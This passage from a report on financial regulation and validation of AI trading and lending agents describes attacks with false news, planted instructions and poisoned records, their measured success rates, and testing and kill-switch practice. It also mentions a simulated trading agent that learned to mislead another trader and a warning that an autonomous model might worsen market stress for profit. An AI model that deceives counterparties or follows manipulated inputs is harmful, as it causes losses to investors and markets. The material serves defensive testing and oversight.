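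Intent is also hard to establish when a software agent does the manipulating, like the trading software that learned in a simulation to mislead another trader. US prosecutors would have to find a person who intended the deception or recklessly ignored it. The EU's "ought to have known" standard may make it easier to hold the firm responsible, especially once the firm has seen the results of such experiments.

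### The United Kingdom

The Bank of England's model risk rules, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital needs with their own models. Their definition of a model is wider than the US one because it includes systems that produce qualitative outputs as well as numbers. A bank could therefore have to list and independently validate an assistant that writes credit memos. The rules do not exclude generative AI, but they do not prescribe tests for planted text. A firm that operates in both countries may have to validate the same assistant under the British definition but not under the US one.

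The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing duties, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Published tests make the harm from false news easier to foresee, so a firm that ignores them faces a growing legal risk. Senior managers are also personally accountable for the areas they run.

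The Bank of England's main concern has been the market as a whole. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms' models might act alike at the same time. It also warned that an autonomous model might learn that it can profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. According to Anand and colleagues, the Bank and the European Central Bank have recently been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

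### The European Union

Three sets of EU rules cover different parts of the problem. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, investment firms, fund managers, insurers and others. It requires them to manage the risks of their technology, test it, report major incidents and control their suppliers. Supervisors can also order the most important firms to undergo simulated attacks at least every three years.

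DORA clearly covers a compromised data server, but it is doubtful whether it covers false news, because it defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems. When a fund's agent buys shares because of a false headline, every system may have worked as designed, without any break-in. The firm could therefore suffer a large loss without having an incident to report.

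The EU's algorithmic-trading rules, part of MiFID II, apply to investment firms whose software decides the details of orders with little or no human involvement. A trading agent fits that description. The firm must test the software before using it, set limits on the price, value and number of orders, monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. These rules go further than the SEC's because they cover the trading firm's own software as well as the broker's connection. But the required tests concern orderly trading and compliance, so a firm could pass them without testing how its agent responds to a false article. The UK has similar rules.

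The AI Act comes closest to describing these attacks. It classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Builders of high-risk systems must protect them against attempts to corrupt training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. An instruction planted in a personal loan application fits that description well, but a forged payslip fits it less well because the model may read the payslip correctly and still reach the wrong decision. The rule doesn't cover Brackwater, which is a company, and trading agents are not on the high-risk list.

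These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. A lender should confirm the date in force before relying on the delay.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for AI risk management between November 2025 and January 2026. The proposal covers all financial institutions and explicitly includes generative AI and agents, which makes it the clearest contrast with SR 26-2. Firms would have to list their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. They would then apply controls for data, testing, human oversight, suppliers and monitoring in proportion to the rating.

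The proposal gives firms twelve months to comply once MAS issues the final text. Guidelines of this kind are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm. The proposal describes testing in general terms, so a firm could satisfy much of it by testing a model thoroughly on unmanipulated data, without measuring how the model responds to an attacker.

### Are new rules needed?

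The argument for relying on existing duties is that they concern outcomes, which change less than technology. An unsuitable recommendation harms a client in the same way whether a person or a model produced it. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes this view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026). The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes the exclusion in SR 26-2 as a challenge to adapt quickly, since other duties still apply. The industry group FINOS advises US banks to stop citing SR 11-7 as the reason to validate generative systems and to rely instead on consumer-protection law, third-party risk and their own governance commitments.

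Detailed rules could also become outdated. A test written in 2024 might have required firms to resist texts that copied the question, because those worked in PoisonedRAG. A firm could have passed that test and still been vulnerable to well-written false news. Order limits don't have this problem, and securities rules already require them in some form.

Critics reply that general duties leave firms to guess what is enough to comply. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves and that standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover. Banks have also asked for clarity, but they want lighter rules. Six months before SR 26-2, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) urged the government to clarify how guidance on models and suppliers applies to AI.

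*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general has urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies that excluded agentic AI. A broad duty is also less effective if examiners hesitate to enforce it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

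For a single firm, the case for relying on existing duties is fairly strong. They already cover most bad loans, unsuitable advice and oversized orders, and a firm that ignored published attacks would struggle to show that it had been careful. But they include no clear expectation that firms test their systems with false but ordinary-looking content. Supervisors could add one through guidance, without a new law.

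The case for new rules is stronger for customers' own agents, where the broker, the developer and the customer can each argue that somebody else was responsible, and for agents that sell together. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, no agent started with more than $30,000 of shares to sell, and no sensible limit at a broker would block an order of that size. The crash would still happen if every firm followed its own rules. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests that cover AI-driven market shocks, which would at least help measure this risk. The evidence that such a crash is likely in real markets is still weak, so measuring the risk should come before new limits on agents.

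### Which weaknesses each rule reaches

In the table, "corrupted tools and records" includes false account data and poisoned memory.

| Rule | False news and documents | Planted instructions | Corrupted tools and records | Orders that are too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Non-generative models only | Generative models are outside its scope | Non-generative models only | No |
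| OCC examiner framework | Examiners may ask | Examiners may ask | Examiners may ask | Examiners may ask |
| US lending duties | If they lead to an unsafe loan | If they lead to an unsafe loan | If they lead to an unsafe loan | Not relevant |
| US advice duties | If the advice is unsuitable | If the advice is unsuitable | If the advice is unsuitable | No |
| SEC market access rule | No | No | No | Yes, at the broker |
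| Market-manipulation law | Punishes the attacker | Probably punishes the attacker | May punish the attacker | No |
| UK model risk rules (SS1/23) | Through validation, at some banks | Through validation, at some banks | Through validation, at some banks | No |
| EU and UK algorithmic-trading rules | Only the resulting orders | Only the resulting orders | Only the resulting orders | Yes, at the trading firm |
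| DORA (EU) | Doubtful | If they compromise a system | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Unclear | Yes, for loans to individuals | Yes, for loans to individuals | Not relevant |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Through general testing | Through general testing | Through supplier and data controls | Through general controls |

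## Validating, monitoring and stopping a system in practice

Few rules tell a firm how to test its model with false news, so the firm has to produce its own evidence that its controls work. In a large bank, people who did not build the system validate it, and internal auditors check the validators' work. A fund the size of the example may have only one risk officer and an outside consultant. Whoever does the review has to check the system itself as well as its documents, because when Wang and Saxena audited the code of seven trading designs, four lacked a component that their paper or documentation described.

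In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, Mushahwar and Rippe (2026) list questions they expect examiners to ask about a control, such as who owns it, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. The two lawyers warn that an answer based on a policy binder is harder to defend than one based on a system log. The table applies that test to eight steps.

| Step | Evidence to ask for | Sign that it is only paperwork |
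|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Logged inputs that match the list | The list names models but no feeds, tools or memories |
| Independent validation | Cases the validators wrote, with raw results | The validators only read the builders' report |
| Adversarial testing | Clean and attacked runs of each case, and a failure threshold set beforehand | A pass mark with no number of cases |
| Supplier evidence | Results for the model version in use, and a duty to report changes | A certificate for the company or an older version |
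| Retesting | A list of changes with a test result beside each | One test a year on a system that changes monthly |
| Logging | A full reconstruction of an order the reviewer picks | Logs that hold the answer but not the retrieved passages |
| Incident response | Notes from a rehearsal with a false story | A plan that covers only outages and break-ins |
| Stopping | The time from the command to the last accepted order | A stop button that nobody has pressed |

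### Inventory and independent validation

An inventory of the model's inputs goes out of date whenever an engineer adds a feed. A reviewer can check it by drawing 50 logged decisions at random and tracing everything the model read to an entry in the inventory. If everything matches, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of decisions involve an unlisted input.

Validators should write their own test cases, because builders tend to test for failures they have already thought of. Zhang and Stadie's forecasting experiments are a good example. They fixed the questions, articles and scoring rules before running anything. They also asked each model about 20 events from 2026 without letting it search. Every model answered "unknown" each time, which suggests that the models weren't remembering the outcomes. They included 24 questions about companies that no article mentioned,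 to see whether an attack affected anything besides its target.

Validators should be cautious about using another language model as the judge. Wang and Saxena compared a model's ratings of the 15 trading designs with their own, and the two disagreed on 53% of the judgements. Orders and forecasts don't need a judge, because ordinary code can compare the clean run with the attacked one, but a credit memo still needs a human reader.

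### Why a vulnerable system can pass

A backtest replays old news and prices. Nearly all of that news is genuine, so a system that treats every story as true scores no worse for it. Zhu and Cai assess trading evidence on seven dimensions, including whether the data was available at the time, how many strategies the researcher tried and which costs the test counted. A backtest could do well on all seven without containing any false stories. Adding false stories doesn't help if the tester looks only at profit, since several of the attacks described earlier increased profit.

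Average accuracy has a similar weakness, because the attacker's lucky guesses can offset the unlucky ones.

A test of whether an agent resists planted instructions does not show whether it resists false information. In Wang and Saxena's tests of the GPT-4o-mini agent, planted instructions changed none of its decisions on Apple in 200 runs, but false information changed 74% in 250 runs. On Dell, the rates were 0.5% and 77%. A firm that tested only planted instructions on these two stocks would have approved the agent. GPT-4o-mini is old, but the five 2026 models in Zhang and Stadie's tests also followed false articles that contained no instructions.

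Even a test with false news can miss some of the damage if it compares only "buy", "sell" and "hold". Of the 2,730 attacks that changed the GPT-4o-mini agent's decision, 4.9% did not change the action but changed the number of shares by at least 67. Such a test would have counted these as failed attacks.

### How many tests are enough

If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is

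1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Successful attacks | Independent cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5% |
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% bound on an attack's success rate may not be low enough. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the firm tested. In the Apple runs, planted instructions succeeded zero times in 200, which gives a bound of 1.5%. That bound does not cover the false information, which worked 74% of the time. Even for planted instructions, 1.5% is too low, because the 200 runs used 20 texts ten times each. Counting each text once gives a bound of 14%.

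Repetition can make an attack look more certain too. Two of Wang and Saxena's texts, both about an executive's disgrace, succeeded on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. If the 150 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 97.6% to 100%. Because repeated runs are nearly identical, Wang and Saxena count stocks instead, which gives the lower limit mentioned earlier:

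0.025^(1/15) ≈ 78%

A tester whose runs vary more can estimate how much the repeats are worth. With m runs per case and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same case,

effective number of cases = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 150 runs fall into 15 groups of ten, they amount to 15 effective cases when the correlation within groups is 1, and about 27 when it is 0.5. Even at 0.5, running ten tests per group instead of one less than doubles the evidence. The money is better spent on new cases from other days and industries, particularly because 15 stocks tested on the same day are also subject to the same market conditions.

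These formulas give an average over the cases tested, but an attacker can choose the most vulnerable case. The false report of weak earnings changed only 22% of decisions on average, but on at least one stock it worked every time. Each of the 22 events that Wang and Saxena compared had at least one such stock. With 15 stocks and three runs on each, some of those perfect scores may be luck. A reviewer should ask for the worst results as well as the average, and for the worst cases to be retested with new wording.

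### Suppliers, changes and logs

Most firms rent their language model, so part of the evidence has to come from the supplier. Guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, call for independent assessments at least once a year, with adversarial testing where applicable. A yearly assessment is useful for judging a supplier's general security, but it may cover a model the supplier has since replaced. The reviewer should ask which version the assessors tested, which attacks they tried and how many times they tried each one.

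FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks in generative AI for finance, warns that suppliers may change a model, or the hidden instructions that accompany it, without telling customers. A firm can reduce this risk by staying on one version of the model, if the supplier allows it. It can also run the same small set of cases every day and investigate when the answers shift. Even with a fixed version, the firm needs to retest because the document store keeps changing. It should also retest when it introduces new passage sizes, feeds, tools or prompts, or raises the order limit, which increases the possible loss even if the model behaves as before.

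A retest should reuse the old cases, because they make it easier to tell whether the new model is worse, and add some new ones, because engineers may have adjusted the system until it passed the old ones. Suppose false stories change 20 of 100 decisions with the old model and 30 of 100 with the new one. Two equally vulnerable models tested on different cases would show a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. Now suppose both models were tested on the same cases, and the new model failed on 12 that the old one resisted but resisted only two that the old one failed. Equally vulnerable models would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.3% of the time.

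Zhu and Cai note that a profitable system may still be unacceptable if nobody can reconstruct the source, the model version or the authorisation behind a trade. The reviewer can test this by picking an order at random and asking for the whole path. The firm should be able to produce the following:

- the text of every passage, tool result and memory that the model read
- the model version, prompt and settings
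- the model's output and the order the software built from it
- the result of each limit check, and the name of anyone who approved the order

The log needs to include the text itself, because an attacker can delete or alter a web page after the trade. This takes little storage, since an assistant that answers 100 questions a day from five passages of 220 words each reads about 110,000 words a day, which is less than a megabyte. The agent should also not be able to write to the log, because false entries could then enter the evidence.

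### Rehearsing an incident and stopping the system

A false headline may cause a large loss without any break-in or outage, so staff may never start a response plan written for those events. The firm should define an incident to include a decision that relied on false information. In a rehearsal, staff receive a harmless invented story that has already reached a test copy of the system. They have to find every answer, note and order that used it, remove the saved copies, and decide what to do with the resulting positions and whom to notify. The most useful record of the rehearsal is a list of what they missed.

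None of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model. A stop that depends on the model is unsafe, because the model may be slow or following an attacker's text. The example fund's stop should disable the agent's login at the broker, cancel its open orders and block new ones until a person restarts the agent.

The time this takes determines how much the agent can trade in the meantime:

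value traded before the stop = orders per minute × minutes to notice and stop × order size

If an agent places one $1 million order a minute and staff take ten minutes to stop it, it can trade $10 million. A limit of three orders a day would cap its trades at $3 million that day, however long staff took. The limit is therefore more dependable protection than the stop, which staff still need for orders within the limit.

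American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes practitioners who doubt that having a kill switch is enough. Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, says a switch that a bank hasn't tested in production "isn't a control". He also wants a rehearsed plan that settles who has authority, what triggers the switch and what replaces the system. Sultan Meghji, a former innovation chief at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, says most institutions have not defined abnormal behaviour, so nobody would know when to use the switch. For the fund, sensible triggers include an unusual number of orders, several orders that rely on one new source, and a mismatch between the agent's record of its positions and the broker's.

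Stopping a system can itself cause harm. If a bank suddenly turns off a system that screens payments for fraud, it must either hold the payments or let them through unchecked. Meghji recommends first slowing the system, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it completely. The fund also has to decide beforehand who will manage the agent's shares after it is stopped.

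The fund can test its stop command on the live connection by placing a one-share order priced so that it won't execute. Someone on the normal duty rota then gives the command, and the broker's records should show that the order was cancelled and that a second order, sent afterwards, failed. The test can also reveal a fault that technical checks would miss, such as the only person with authority to stop the system being on holiday.

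### How common these practices are

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI. 46% said they partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Suppliers provided about a third of the applications, and 2% of all applications made decisions fully autonomously. These figures predate most trading agents. According to the UK Government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, the two regulators are working on an update.

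The most quoted US figure is that 72% of banks lack kill switches for AI or procedures for reporting its failures. It comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals in April. But the survey did not ask whether their banks had either. It asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" and reported these answers:

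| Weakest area | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory reporting of AI failures | 87 | 37.8% |
| Kill-switch protocols | 79 | 34.3% |
| Putting things right for customers | 36 | 15.7% |
| Preparedness for adversarial attacks | 28 | 12.2% |

The 72% is the sum of the top two rows. Each respondent could name only one of the four procedures as the weakest, even if their bank had none of them. A banker whose institution has a well-tested switch could still have named it because the other three procedures were even better. If the four were equally weak everywhere and people chose at random, any two would together get about 50%. The survey also counted people rather than banks, so several respondents may work for the same bank.

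The wording changed as the figure spread. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) said 34.35% of respondents reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker then ran a headline saying that 72% of banks "lack" kill switches and failure reporting, although the article gave the actual question. Wang and Saxena repeated "lack" in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, but Corporate Compliance Insights correctly described these as the two areas where respondents felt least prepared.

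The survey does support the narrower conclusion that many bankers regard reporting and stopping as their weakest points. Only 12% chose attacks, but this doesn't show that banks are better prepared for them. Wolters Kluwer itself suggests that attacks may feel more distant. Asked about outside suppliers, 35% of respondents said that continuous monitoring was the hardest risk to manage, which fits the problem of unannounced model changes.

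Neither survey measured how many firms test their systems with false but ordinary-looking news. A better question for the next survey would be when the firm last stopped a live AI system in a test and how long the system took to stop.

### The financial-sector framework

On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. More than 100 financial institutions contributed, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms, hosts the documents. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents the framework as a practical tool that should also speed up AI adoption.

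KPMG helped to write the framework and explains how it works in *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). A firm first answers a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. The stage determines how many of the 230 control objectives apply, from 21 for a firm that hardly uses AI to all 230 for one that has built it into critical decisions. The example fund's order agent would probably put the fund in the last stage. For each objective, a reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence.

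That guide is the most useful part for a reviewer because it describes what evidence might show that a control works. But the framework is voluntary and does not certify anything. KPMG says that it is neither a risk assessment nor a complete list of risks, and that following the examples does not guarantee compliance. The firm must decide which attacks to test, how many cases to run and what result counts as a failure. A firm could therefore try only planted instructions and still record a security test against the relevant objective. The framework also draws on SR 11-7, which US regulators replaced two months later.

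FINOS's catalogue is more specific about language models. It covers planted instructions in retrieved documents, unannounced model updates and answers that vary between runs, and links the risks to regulations and standards. It is a good source of questions for an inventory, but matching a system to every entry does not test the system.

### TraderBench

The public benchmark *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 42 scored tasks in four equally weighted sections: finding financial facts, financial reasoning, options, and cryptocurrency trading. Only the six cryptocurrency tasks involve manipulation. In these, the models trade on four versions of historical prices: unchanged, with random noise, with a mixture of noise and false trends, and with false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score combines return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades,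 and the largest fall in value.

| Model | Unchanged | Noise | Noise and false trends | False signals | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 44.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 33.2 |

Gemma3-27B has the best weighted score of all 12 models even though simple noise cut its score by 28 points. Its strong result on unchanged prices, which count for 40% of the weighted score, hid this weakness. Grok 4.1 Fast looks the most stable of the four, but it and six other models scored between about 32 and 34 whatever happened to the prices, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a fixed strategy, probably one that hardly trades. An agent that never trades would also have an attack success rate of zero, so a reviewer who sees a very low rate should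 check that the agent still responds to real news.

The overall score is an even weaker measure of resistance to manipulation. Altered prices account for 60% of one of the four sections, or 15% of the total. None of the changes involves false news, so a model could earn full marks and still sell everything after reading an invented headline. The tests also ran only once per model, without confidence intervals, and newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested.

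TraderBench provides good evidence on how to score a test. When three models graded the same GPT-5.2 answers on a task of finding financial facts, the scores ranged from 49 to 78. For cryptocurrency trading, where code calculates the result from the trades, the scores differed by only 0.3 points. If a supplier reports a score from a language model, the reviewer should ask which model was the judge and have a second model grade the same answers.

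In a backtest, an agent may also have memorised the outcome. *AI-Trader* (2025) avoids this problem by running agents in live US, Chinese and cryptocurrency markets. Most of the agents earned poor returns and managed risk badly. The benchmark can help a firm decide whether an agent can trade at all, but it measures trading skill and would not replace a test with planted news.
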